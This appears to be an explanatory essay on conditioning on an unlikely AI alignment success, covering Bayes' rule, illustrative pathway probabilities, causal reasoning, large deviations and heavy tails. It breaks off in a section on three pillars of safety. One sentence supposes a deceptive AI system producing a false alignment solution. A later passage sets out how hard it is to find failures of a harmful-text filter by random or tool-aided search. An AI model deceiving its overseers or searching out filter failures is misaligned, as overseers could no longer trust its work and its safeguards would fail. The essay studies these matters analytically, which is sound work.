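# Conditioning on Unlikely Successes in AI Safety Scenarios

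## What it means to condition on an unlikely success

Conditioning on an unlikely success means assuming that a good outcome that looked improbable beforehand has happened, then asking what most probably caused it. In probability theory, conditioning on an event means considering only the worlds in which it happened and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. A "world" is one complete way that things might go. The technique is much older than its use in AI safety. A physician who reasons back from a symptom to a disease, for example, is conditioning in this sense.

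In AI safety, the unlikely success is usually a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Few people expect a solution soon. In mid-2026, 218 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce by June 30, 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI (*Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*).

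Suppose researchers solve alignment by a certain date, though few people expected them to. The problem may have turned out far easier than people feared, governments may have halted AI development long enough for slow work to finish, or somebody may have solved a hard problem quickly. Each of these is a pathway, a sequence of events and background facts that leads to the outcome. Conditioning on the success means assuming it happened and working out how likely each pathway is under that assumption.

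### Bayes' rule

A prior probability is the probability one gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and about 1.36 million of them died that year, so the probability of death given old age was 8.2%. The probability of old age given death was 57%, because 2.4 million Americans of all ages died that year. The question at hand is how likely it is that an early solution came from an easy problem, which is easy to confuse with how likely an easy problem is to yield an early solution.

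Bayes' rule connects the two directions, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If one patient in five is sick, the odds of sick to healthy are 1 : 4. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and a likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by another's. The rule for two hypotheses is then:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

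The posterior odds, meaning the odds after the evidence, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the patient above a test that is positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1, so it moves the odds of sickness from 1 : 4 to 3 : 4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%, and the patient is still more likely healthy than sick.

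P(E) does not appear in the rule because it cancels when the probability of one hypothesis is divided by that of the other. This lets one compare two explanations of an improbable event without knowing how improbable the event was. Soares (2016) points out in *Odds form to probability form* that turning odds back into probabilities requires a list of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. If the list omits a pathway, that pathway gets no probability and the others look more likely than they are.

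### Three pathways to an early success

An early success means that researchers have actually solved alignment before a stated near date, when few expected them to have done so. The numbers below are unmeasured and only illustrate the reasoning. Every world falls into one of three groups: worlds where alignment is easy (with or without a pause), worlds where it is hard and there is a long pause in AI development, and worlds where it is hard and there is no pause.

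| Pathway | Prior | Chance of early success | Prior × chance | Share of early successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 75% |
| Hard problem, long pause | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 19% |
| Hard problem, no pause | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.0017 | 6% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0267 | 100% |

The products sum to 0.0267, which is the probability of early success. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The odds form gives the same result faster. Multiplying prior odds of 2 : 1 : 17 by relative likelihoods of 100 : 50 : 1 gives posterior odds of 200 : 50 : 17.

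Before conditioning on success, a hard problem with no pause is by far the most likely of the three scenarios. Afterwards it is the least likely, because its prior was seventeen times that of a hard problem with a pause, but success was fifty times less likely in it. The easy problem becomes the dominant pathway, meaning that it holds most of the probability given success, although its prior was only one in ten and even an easy problem usually goes unsolved by the date. Pathways rank by the product of their prior and the probability of success in them, and in some systems the top pathway holds almost all of the probability.

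A pessimist who thinks early success ten times less likely in each of these worlds gets the same shares. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses three murder suspects to show that only the relative likelihoods matter, so a factor common to all of them cancels out. People can therefore disagree a lot about whether alignment will be solved early and still agree about how that would happen.

Researchers disagree about how likely it is that alignment is easy. In 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because current methods looked sufficient and more speculative work had "no point". *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is more guarded. Leike, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, reports that simple interventions have worked very well on current models, but that overseeing systems whose actions people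 can no longer understand remains an unsolved problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), by a colleague of Leike's, uses a scale of difficulty from the steam engine to the Apollo programme and beyond, and argues that little evidence so far rules out Apollo-level difficulty. Good behaviour in models that people can still check is weak evidence of how models will behave when people can no longer check them.

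The 75% in the table depends on the guess that the problem has a one in ten chance of being easy. If we raise that prior to 0.40 and offset the change in the probability of hard worlds without a pause, an easy problem accounts for 93% of early successes. If we lower it to 0.02 in the same way, an easy problem accounts for 37%, and the long pause has the largest share at 46%.

### Early success and apparent success

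People would observe only an apparent early success, in which someone announces a solution and it wins wide acceptance, whether or not it works. The Metaculus question is also closer to measuring apparent success, since it is about an announcement.

This example keeps the same three pathways but assumes that every true solution is accepted and that a false solution is accepted in 3% of the other worlds. True successes still have a probability of 0.0267. The other worlds have a combined probability of 0.9733, and 3% of that is 0.0292. Apparent success therefore has a probability of 0.0559, and about 52% of apparent successes are mistaken.

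An error rate as low as 3% does this much damage because true successes are so rare. Similarly, most people who test positive for a rare disease are healthy, even when the test is fairly accurate. With these numbers, mistakes make up 27% of apparent successes at an error rate of 1%, half at about 2.7%, and 78% at 10%.

It is easy to slip from "alignment was solved" to "everyone agreed that alignment was solved", but this small change in wording changes the event being explained and the dominant pathway. Given early success, the most likely explanation was that the problem was easy. Given apparent success, it is that people have accepted a solution that does not work, and 87% of those mistakes happen in worlds where the problem is hard and there was no pause. True solutions to an easy problem fall to 36%. The mistake may be honest, or a deceptive AI system may have deliberately produced a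 false solution.

How we learn a fact can be evidence beyond the fact itself, even when the report is accurate. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, start from the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Conditioning only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3 leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the contestant also knows that the host opened door 3. The host had to open it if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if the car is behind door 1. If the host picks at random when there is a choice, opening door 3 is twice as likely when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so the contestant should switch to door 2.

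The exact requirement is called coarsening at random. When reports are always true, conditioning on the reported fact alone gives the right answer only if the report was equally probable in every world where the fact holds. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition rarely holds. It could easily fail for alignment. Suppose people never accept a false solution, but accept a true solution to an easy problem only half the time, perhaps because it looks too simple to be right. The three pathways then make up 60%, 30% and 10% of accepted solutions instead of 75%, 19% and 6%.

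### Conditioning, intervention and counterfactual

All of this arithmetic concerns what an observation reveals, but people often read the results as answers to other questions. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. An example of seeing is asking what a symptom reveals about a disease. An example of doing is asking whether my headache will go if I take aspirin, and an example of imagining is asking whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. No amount of information from a lower level can by itself answer a question at a higher one.

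Conditioning on a success means treating it as an observation and inferring what probably led to it, whereas reasoning about an intervention means working out what would follow if someone brought a thing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains the difference with a gas grill. A low flame is evidence about where the gas knob is set. But if someone sets the flame low by some other means, the flame is not evidence about the knob, because its usual causes no longer control it. In the mathematics, one replaces the equation that determined the flame with the chosen value. The flame's effects still change (the meat comes out rare), while its causes stay as they were.

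The same holds for alignment. Observing an early success raises the probability that the problem was easy from 10% to 75%. If an outside benefactor instead provided a working solution regardless of how hard the problem was, the solution would have many consequences, but the probability that the problem was easy would stay at 10%.

Mistakes matter more in practice when they concern the earlier events that people might try to bring about. The encyclopedia's example is Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she does not. If she instead decides whether to eat one independently of the deficiency, the probability is 26% either way, because eating a banana is normally a sign of the deficiency but does not cause migraines.

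Pauses in AI development could be associated with success partly because unusually capable governments tend to choose them. In the table, hard worlds with a pause reach early success 10% of the time. Suppose that four fifths of those pauses happen under unusually capable governments, and that 12% of those worlds succeed, compared with 2% of the paused worlds with ordinary governments. The weighted average is the 10% in the table. Suppose also that only one hard world in ten has an unusually capable government. Then a pause imposed on a randomly chosen hard world would lead to early success only about 3% of the time, because most of the success in the table came from worlds with capable governments.

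The economist Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, would guide policy using betting markets on what will happen if a given decision goes ahead, and it runs into this difficulty. Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that even perfect conditional probabilities show what to expect if one observes a decision, which is not what to expect if one makes it. Hanson (2025), in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. They do, just as randomization works in drug trials, because a random choice has no common cause with the outcome. But nobody is likely to decide on a worldwide pause at random, so the objection still mostly holds for the largest decisions.

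Finally, a counterfactual question is about how a particular past would have gone if one fact had been different. Suppose the problem was hard, a pause took place and early success followed. Would that success have come without the pause? The standard method is to use everything observed to update beliefs about the background conditions, change the one fact in question, and work out the result with the updated background. For simplicity, now assume that pauses occur at random among hard worlds. Of every 1,000 hard worlds, 100 would succeed with a pause and 2 without one. If a pause never does harm, those 2 are among the 100, so the probability that this world would have succeeded without the pause is 2%. If a pause can also do harm, the probability is lower. The 2% is ten times the 0.2% in the table for a hard world with no pause, because the success is evidence that this world had favourable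 background conditions.

Counterfactuals of this standard kind don't allow reasoning from a supposed event back to its causes, so we can't use them to conclude that if the meat had been rare, the flame would have been low. This is a problem for anyone who asks how researchers would have solved alignment if they had done it by 2025, because that question requires reasoning back to causes. Standard counterfactuals keep the background conditions of the actual world and change its causal laws at one point. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an alternative that keeps the laws and lets the background differ, which makes it suitable for diagnosis. Conditioning on a future success is similar but easier, because nothing has yet happened to contradict the premise. With a past date, one must also decide how far the imagined background may depart from the real one, and the answer can depend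 heavily on that choice.

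## Why a rare outcome usually takes its least unlikely pathway

In the table of three pathways to an early success, an easy problem accounted for 75% of the probability. In systems with very many parts, the most likely pathway often accounts for nearly all of it. Large deviations theory, the branch of probability theory that studies how fast the chances of rare events shrink as a system grows, explains why. The mathematician Frank den Hollander summarized its main lesson in a textbook, writing that a large deviation happens "in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". Mathematicians developed the theory for things with many similar parts, such as gases and insurance claims, so it may not carry over to AI scenarios.

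### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

A fair coin tossed 100 times usually lands heads between 40 and 60 times. To find how likely 70 heads are, write n for the number of tosses and s for the fraction of heads. All 2ⁿ sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, so the probability of a fraction s is the number of sequences with ns heads, divided by 2ⁿ:

P(s) = (1 / 2ⁿ) × n! / [(ns)! × (n − ns)!]

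Factorials of large numbers are awkward, so Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, replaces them with Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ nⁿe⁻ⁿ. The powers of e and of n cancel between top and bottom, which leaves:

P(s) ≈ e^(−n × I(s)), where I(s) = ln 2 + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The rate function I(s) measures how fast a result becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows, so a lower rate means a less unlikely result. At s = 0.5 the rate is zero, because half heads is the typical result. At s = 0.7 it is 0.693 − 0.250 − 0.361 = 0.082, so each extra toss multiplies the chance of getting 70% heads by about e^(−0.082), or 0.92.

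For 100 tosses this gives e^(−8.2), or about 0.00027. The exact chance of at least 70 heads is about 0.00004, so the estimate is nearly seven times too high. The missing factor of about 0.15, called the prefactor, comes partly from a square root that the short form of Stirling's approximation leaves out and partly from adding the chances of 71 heads, 72 heads and so on. These extra results do not affect the rate, because their chances fall so quickly. Given at least 70 heads, the chance of exactly 70 is 59% and the chance of no more than 72 is 94%.

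| Tosses | Estimate e^(−0.082n) | Exact chance of at least 70% heads | Estimate ÷ exact | Rate implied by the exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 0.176 |
| 100 | 0.00027 | 0.000039 | 6.8 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁸ | 21 | 0.085 |

The last column is minus the logarithm of the exact chance, divided by the number of tosses. It approaches 0.082 as n grows, even though the estimate is off by a growing factor. A 21-fold error hardly matters when the probability has fallen by 36 orders of magnitude, but it would matter a lot when deciding whether a chance is 1% or 20%. As the online notebook *Large Deviations* points out, the theory gives only the exponential rate, and only in the limit of large n.

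Large-deviation rates often estimate the ratio of two rare events' probabilities more accurately than either probability alone. Suppose someone reports at least 70 heads in 100 tosses, and we want the probability that there were at least 80. The rate for 80% heads is 0.193. The lecture notes *General Theory of Large Deviations* explain that the conditional probability shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the two events' rates, here 0.110. The estimate is therefore e^(−11.0), or 0.000016, and the exact answer is 0.000014. The estimate is close because the two events have similar prefactors, which mostly cancel in the ratio, much as P(E) cancels in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

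### Cramér, Sanov and the tilted coin

Counting sequences works for coins but not for quantities that can take any value. In 1938 the statistician Harald Cramér found a general method for averages of independent quantities that all follow the same distribution. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete et al., 2025) traces his interest to the distribution of insurance claims. An insurer can easily predict its average claim over many customers, but it goes bankrupt when the average is far too high.

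Let X be a single claim or toss, and write E[ ] for an expected value. Cramér's theorem is:

P(average of n draws ≈ s) ≈ e^(−n × I(s)), where I(s) = the maximum over k of [ks − λ(k)] and λ(k) = ln E[e^(kX)]

The formula comes from a simple bound. For any positive k, if the average of n draws is at least s, then e raised to k times their total is at least e^(kns). The expected value of that exponential is e^(nλ(k)), and the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level. The chance of an average of at least s is therefore at most e^(−n[ks − λ(k)]). This holds for every positive k, so the formula uses the k that gives the tightest bound. By Cramér's theorem, no better exponent exists.

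For the coin, let heads count as 1 and tails as 0. Then λ(k) = ln[(1 + e^k)/2], the best k for 70% heads is ln(7/3) or about 0.847, and the rate is 0.593 − 0.511 = 0.082, as before. Every estimate in the table was too high because the derivation gives an upper limit on the exact chance at any n. The method requires E[e^(kX)] to be finite for some positive k. Heavy-tailed quantities don't meet this condition because single enormous values are too common.

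An average can hide a lot about how it came about. Sanov's theorem, published in 1957, covers the frequency of each possible result. If outcome j has probability pⱼ and one asks for the chance that it turns up with frequency qⱼ instead, then:

P(frequencies ≈ q) ≈ e^(−n × D(q‖p)), where D(q‖p) = the sum over j of qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when they are the same. For a coin, it reduces to the rate function already derived.

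With three possible results, the theorem can rank different ways of reaching the same average. An example in Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015) uses the values −1, 0 and 1, each equally likely. Think of them as a loss, a draw and a win, and suppose that a player's average over many games is 3/7. Here are some of the ways that this could happen:

| Losses | Draws | Wins | Average | Rate |
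|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0.143 |
| 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0.416 |
| 2/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 0.500 |

Over 100 games, the player who never loses is hundreds of billions of times less likely than the player with the mixed record, if we ignore prefactors. The mixed record has the lowest rate of any record averaging at least 3/7. The Tel Aviv notes prove that, given an average of at least 3/7, the frequencies converge to those of the mixed record as the number of games grows.

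In the mixed record, draws are twice as common as losses and wins are twice as common as draws. This regular pattern is the result of tilting, which means reweighting a distribution so that the rare outcome becomes typical, while changing the distribution as little as possible. One multiplies each original probability p(x) by e^(kx) and rescales:

q(x) = e^(kx) × p(x) / E[e^(kX)]

Relative entropy measures the change here, and k is the value that gives the required average. For the coin, e^k is 7/3. Multiplying the probability of heads by 7/3 raises it from 1/2 to 7/6, tails stay at 1/2, and rescaling gives 0.7 and 0.3. So once we know that 70% of the tosses were heads, each toss behaves nearly like one from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If we know only that at least 70 of 100 tosses were heads, the exact chance that any particular toss was heads is 70.7%. Programmers also use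 tilting to make rare outcomes common in simulations.

The conditioned coin matches the tilted coin only approximately. Given exactly 70 heads in 100 tosses, any two tosses are both heads 48.8% of the time, compared with 49% for independent tosses of the tilted coin. The difference is larger over long stretches, since a run of 71 heads is impossible when the total is exactly 70. But with both coins, the extra heads are typically spread over the whole sequence. A streak of 40 heads followed by an ordinary 30 in the last 60 tosses also makes 70, but only about four in a billion of the sequences with exactly 70 heads begin that way.

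The luck is spread less evenly when the parts of a system differ. For a bell-shaped quantity with variance σ², Burenev and colleagues show that tilting raises the mean by kσ², so the most variable parts move the most. Suppose two independent bell-shaped factors add up to a result, and one has three times the standard deviation of the other. If the result is far above its expected value, the more variable factor accounts for nine tenths of the excess on average. *How to Build a Probability Microscope*, an article in Nautilus by the statistician David Steinsaltz, gives the example of a telephone network shared by callers and video gamers. The two groups use the same capacity on average, but each gamer takes up five lines at once. When the network overloads, the gamers are using about 8% more lines than the callers.

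### Whole histories and the most probable path

A pathway to an early success is a history, in which the order of events can matter. In the 1970s the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell extended the theory to systems that move over time under small random disturbances, work that *Most Probable KAM Tori in Stochastic Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) summarises. Imagine a particle in a valley, with a second valley beyond a ridge. The slope pulls the particle downhill while random jolts push it about. If x is its position, U(x) the height of the ground and ε the strength of the noise, then it moves according to:

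dx = −U′(x) dt + √ε dW

Here dW is a tiny random jolt. Without noise the particle would never leave its valley. With a little noise it will cross eventually, after many failed climbs. The probability of a particular path is roughly e^(−A/ε), where A is the path's action:

A = ½ ∫ (v + U′(x))² dt

The velocity v would equal −U′(x) if the slope acted alone, so the bracket measures how much the jolts change it. Sliding downhill adds nothing to the action. To find the path up with the least action, we can rewrite the square as (v − U′)² + 4vU′. The last term integrates to four times the height climbed, whatever the route, so the action is at least twice the height of the ridge. It comes closest to that minimum when v = U′, so the particle climbs by reversing the path it would take sliding down. Physicists call this most probable path the instanton.

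So rare histories can be quite predictable. If the ridge has two passes and one is lower, nearly all crossings use the lower pass when the noise is weak enough. According to Nautilus, the load on the telephone network almost always follows the same curve in the seconds before an overload, rising gradually and then sharply. The article also describes models of ageing in which a person's vitality drifts downwards at random and low vitality makes death more likely. A person could reach a great age by declining as usual and repeatedly escaping death, or by having an unusual run of good health. In a typical model, most very old people had an unusual run of good health.

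### How one pathway comes to dominate

Touchette states the general rule as the contraction principle. When an outcome can come about in several ways, its rate is the lowest of their rates:

I(outcome) = the minimum of I(pathway) over all pathways that lead to the outcome

The ratio between two exponentials with different rates grows exponentially with n. Take two pathways with rates of 0.08 and 0.10, and ignore their prefactors. The odds in favor of the more likely pathway are e^(0.02n) to 1. At n = 10 they are 1.2 to 1, so that pathway has 55% of the probability. At n = 100 they are about 7 to 1, and its share is 88%. At n = 1,000 they are about 485 million to 1. In the example with two passes, 1/ε takes the place of n, so the lower pass comes to dominate as the noise weakens.

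Meanwhile, both pathways become very unlikely as n grows. The better one has a probability of about 0.0003 at n = 100 and about 10⁻³⁵ at n = 1,000. The theory therefore gives near-certainty about how an event happened only when the event almost never happens. There must also be a single best pathway, which Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, makes a condition for replacing a sum by its largest term. For example, a particle facing two identical passes takes each about half the time, however weak the noise.

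### What carries over to AI scenarios

The theory applies most directly to AI safety when a system faces many similar events. Jan Kirchner, an AI safety researcher, used it to compare bad luck with deliberate attack. He measures an event's surprise in nats, as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. To find a safety scheme's failure rate, he looks for the sequence of events that makes it fail with the least extra surprise relative to an ordinary sequence.

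In Kirchner's example, a company buys and sells houses, has a fixed probability of profiting on each deal, and fails if too many deals go wrong. The order of the good and bad deals doesn't affect the total surprise, so the least surprising failure is one with just enough bad deals. The extra surprise per deal is the relative entropy between the usual mix of good and bad deals and the mix in that failure, as in Sanov's theorem.

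The chance of failure by bad luck shrinks exponentially with the number of events, but the surprise needed to cause a failure grows only linearly. With a rate of 0.082, going from 100 events to 200 cuts the estimated chance of failure from 0.00027 to 0.00000007, while the surprise only doubles, from 8.2 nats to 16.5. The lower chance is reassuring if the events are random, but less so if an attacker can choose them.

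Kirchner applies this to a filter that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained to block harmful text. The filter reduced harmful outputs from 2.5% to 0.003%, and training against attacks reduced them to 0.002%. Overall, the rate fell more than a thousandfold, but in nats it only rose from about 3.7 to 10.8. An attacker who tried 50,000 random inputs would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Redwood also found that searching with special tools was about a thousand times more effective than naive sampling, which fits Kirchner's argument. But nats are a rough guide to the work involved, because an attacker who understands the filter doesn't have to search at random.

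Early success in alignment is a different sort of event, because it happens at most once and depends on a few large factors, such as how hard the problem is and whether governments agree to a pause. The theory requires one n that makes every pathway less likely as it grows, and it is hard to say what that would be here. The number of research problems to solve, the number of companies that must keep to an agreement, and the number of years a pause must last each affect only some pathways. For example, a pause that governments must renew every year, with an 80% chance each time, has about an 11% chance of surviving ten renewals, but the number of renewals doesn't affect how likely the problem is to be easy.

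If there is such an n, it is probably small, and then prefactors matter as much as rates. At n = 10, a pathway with a rate of 0.10 and twice the prefactor is more likely than one with a rate of 0.08. Early success also isn't rare in the relevant sense, since its probability in the illustrative table is 2.7%, nearly 700 times the chance of 70 heads in 100 tosses. Bayes' rule holds for any n, so the 75% share for an easy problem follows from the numbers in that table, but no theorem implies that the share should be close to 100%.

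Not knowing the probabilities causes a further problem, because a large n multiplies errors in the estimated rates as well as the differences between them. Suppose we estimate two rates at 0.08 and 0.10, and each estimate could be off by 0.02. At n = 1,000, we could be almost sure that one pathway dominates without knowing which one.

The dominant pathway can also come from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the coin is biased and lands heads 70% of the time. A biased coin gives at least 70 heads in 100 tosses 55% of the time, so after such a result, the odds are about 140 to 1 that the coin is biased. Similarly, Burenev and colleagues add one shared random factor to an average of many independent quantities. As the number of quantities grows, the probability of each result then decays exponentially at the lower of the rates under the factor's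 two possible values, and the factor's own probability affects only the prefactor. An unlikely but fixed background fact reduces the probability of the outcome only once, however many tosses there are, while the luck needed from a fair coin becomes less likely as the tosses increase. Even someone who gives a low prior to the problem being easy therefore has good reason to take that possibility seriously as an explanation of early success.

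### Many mediocre pathways

Several worse pathways can also be more probable together than the single best one. At n = 100, eight pathways with a rate of 0.10 are together more probable than one with a rate of 0.08. At n = 1,000, about 485 million would be needed. Any fixed number of worse pathways therefore becomes less probable than the best one as n grows, which the *General Theory of Large Deviations* notes call "fastest rate wins".

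But larger systems usually also have more pathways. If the number of pathways at the higher rate grows as e^(0.03n), there are about 20 of them at n = 100. Together they have a rate of 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07, which makes them more likely than the single pathway at 0.08, and increasingly so as n grows.

Something similar happens with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet all heads almost never happens, because more than 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads. The "least unlikely way" in den Hollander's maxim is a class of similar histories, whose rate depends on both how many histories it contains and how likely each one is.

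Histories in a coin problem can be grouped naturally by their number of heads, but AI scenarios have no agreed grouping, and the choice of grouping can change the ranking. If someone splits the easy problem into ten methods that might work, each with an equal share of its 75%, then each method has 7.5% and the long pause ranks first with 19%, although nobody has learned anything new about alignment. The same thing happens less visibly when a writer describes one pathway as a detailed story and another in a general phrase, because the phrase covers many more histories. The best grouping depends on the question. A funder choosing between methods needs the separate shares of 7.5%, while someone asking whether the problem was easy needs their total.

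## Many small gains or one large break

When a fair coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, the extra heads are usually spread throughout the sequence, because no toss can add more than one. By contrast, if a hundred strangers together own ten billion dollars, most likely one of them is a billionaire and the others have ordinary savings. An early success could likewise come from modest gains in many areas or from one very large break. Which is more likely depends mainly on how often a single contribution can be enormous.

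### Conspiracy and catastrophe

The tail of a distribution covers its extreme values. Lehtomaa's *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls a quantity X heavy-tailed if E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every positive s, and light-tailed otherwise. Roughly, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so Cramér's theorem does not cover it.

An exponential quantity, with P(X > x) = e^(−x), has a light tail. It exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. A Pareto quantity, with P(X > x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, has a heavy tail. If α is 2, it exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400.

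*Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) contrasts two ways in which a system can end up far from its usual state. Under the conspiracy principle, which governs light-tailed systems, every part behaves a little differently from usual, as if the parts had conspired. Heavy-tailed systems follow the catastrophe principle, in which a few parts take extreme values while the rest behave normally. When one extreme value is enough, mathematicians speak of a single big jump. Despite the principles' names, the mathematics applies equally well to welcome outcomes.

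For n independent heavy-tailed quantities with the same distribution, Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state the single big jump as follows, for large x:

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(the largest > x) ≈ n × P(X > x)

The n appears because any one of the quantities can be the large one. Suppose there are 100 Pareto quantities with α = 2, whose total averages 200. The chance that at least one exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 10,000. Two values above 500 would raise the total about as much, but the chance of getting two is about 1 in 13 million. Each quantity is four times as likely to exceed 500 as to exceed 1,000, but that doesn't make up for needing two.

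### Splitting a large total between two variables

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent with the same density f, and suppose we learn that they add up to d. The density of X₁ at x is then proportional to f(x) × f(d − x), so we can compare ways of splitting d between X₁ and X₂ by comparing this product.

If two independent standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables sum to d, the probability density of a split into x and d − x is proportional to e^(−[x² + (d − x)²]/2). The sum of squares is smallest when x is d/2, so an even split is the most likely. Given the total, each variable has a standard deviation of about 0.71, however large d is. If the total is 10, each variable almost always lies between 3 and 7, and for larger totals the shares are even closer to half.

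For exponential variables the product is e^(−x) × e^(−(d − x)) = e^(−d). Since x has dropped out, every split is equally likely.

For Pareto variables with α = 2, the product is proportional to 1/[x(d − x)]³. If the total is 100, a 1 and 99 split has about 16,000 times the density of a 50 and 50 split, because 1 × 99 is much smaller than 50 × 50.

| Variables | Total | Likeliest split | Chance that one variable supplies over 90% |
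|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10 | Even | 1 in 65 million |
| Exponential | Any | All equally likely | 20% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 100 | One variable near its minimum | 98% |

With a total of 1,000, the chance in the Pareto case rises to 99.98%.

Lehtomaa shows that the split depends on how ln f curves at large values. If it curves downwards, as for the Gaussian, each variable's share typically approaches one half. If it curves upwards, one variable typically accounts for nearly all of the total. Light-tailed densities usually have the downward curve and heavy-tailed densities the upward one. One exception is the density proportional to e^(−x−√x), which has a light tail, but its logarithm curves upwards, so one of the two variables still accounts for nearly all of a sufficiently large total.

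The result also depends on conditioning on the total. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2024) instead conditions on both variables exceeding a high threshold. For Pareto variables with α = 2, the larger one then makes up about 61% of the total on average, whatever the threshold. So if an outcome requires every part to go unusually well, one big jump cannot produce it, even when the tails are heavy.

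### Moderately rare outcomes and limited jumps

Heavy tails do not guarantee a big jump when the outcome is only moderately unlikely. For many heavy-tailed quantities with a finite variance σ², Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give an approximation with one term for each principle:

P(total exceeds its mean by x) ≈ P(Z > x/(σ√n)) + n × P(one quantity exceeds its mean by x)

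Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The first term is the chance of many small gains, and the second is the chance of one jump. Suppose we add 100 Pareto quantities with α = 3 and an average total of 150. For a total of 200, the first term is about 4 in a billion and the second is about 7 in 10,000, so a jump almost certainly produced it. For a total of about 169, the terms are 1.5% and 1.2%.

Those last two terms add up to 2.7%, the same as the probability of early success in the illustrative table of three pathways. The approximation is rough for only 100 quantities, but it shows that an outcome with that probability could easily come about through either many small gains or one large break. Heavy tails alone would make a single break the obvious explanation only if we conditioned on a much less likely outcome.

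Contributions may also be heavy-tailed only up to a limit. A method for checking an AI system's reasoning, for example, might be extremely valuable but could not also negotiate a treaty. Kerriou and Mörters (2022) prove in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* that, in this case, a very large total comes from the smallest number of big jumps needed to produce it, while everything else stays ordinary. If the total must rise by two and a half times the limit on one jump, there will be three big jumps.

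Kerriou and Mörters apply this to a network in which each point sends arrows to all the points within a random, heavy-tailed distance. When the network has far more arrows than usual, a few points send nearly all of the extra arrows, but no point receives more than a tiny fraction of them. Alignment research could show the same pattern. If one general method brought modest improvements on hundreds of separate problems, the progress would look like many small gains when counted by problem but one large break when counted by method.

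### How the run-up differs

The principles also differ in what happens before the outcome. Under weak light-tailed noise, a particle climbs smoothly out of its valley. In Wang and Rhee's heavy-tailed version, the particle stays near the bottom, sliding back after each ordinary jolt, until one very large jolt throws it over the ridge. When they cap jolt size so that one jolt is not enough, the simulated particle escapes after two large ones and otherwise behaves as usual.

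If the noise has light tails, the time to escape the valley grows exponentially as the noise weakens, at a rate set by the height of the ridge. With heavy tails, it grows only as a power law and depends on the width of the valley rather than the height of the ridge, because a single large jump can cross the ridge without climbing it.

If early success comes from many small gains, we should expect visible progress in the years before it, like the rising load on a telephone network before an overload. If it comes from one break, those years could look ordinary, and a lack of recent progress would be little evidence of whether success was near. The heavy-tailed theory also predicts less, because it gives the number of big jumps but leaves their timing and size random even after we condition on the outcome.

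### Three pillars

Some people in AI safety picture avoiding an AI catastrophe as depending on three things: technical alignment research, careful decisions about whether to deploy a system, and coordination among everyone who could deploy one. In this picture, success takes 100 points in total, which the three might contribute as 33, 33 and 34, or as 90, 5 and 5. This is broader than early success, since a lasting agreement not to deploy dangerous systems could prevent a catastrophe while alignment remained unsolved.

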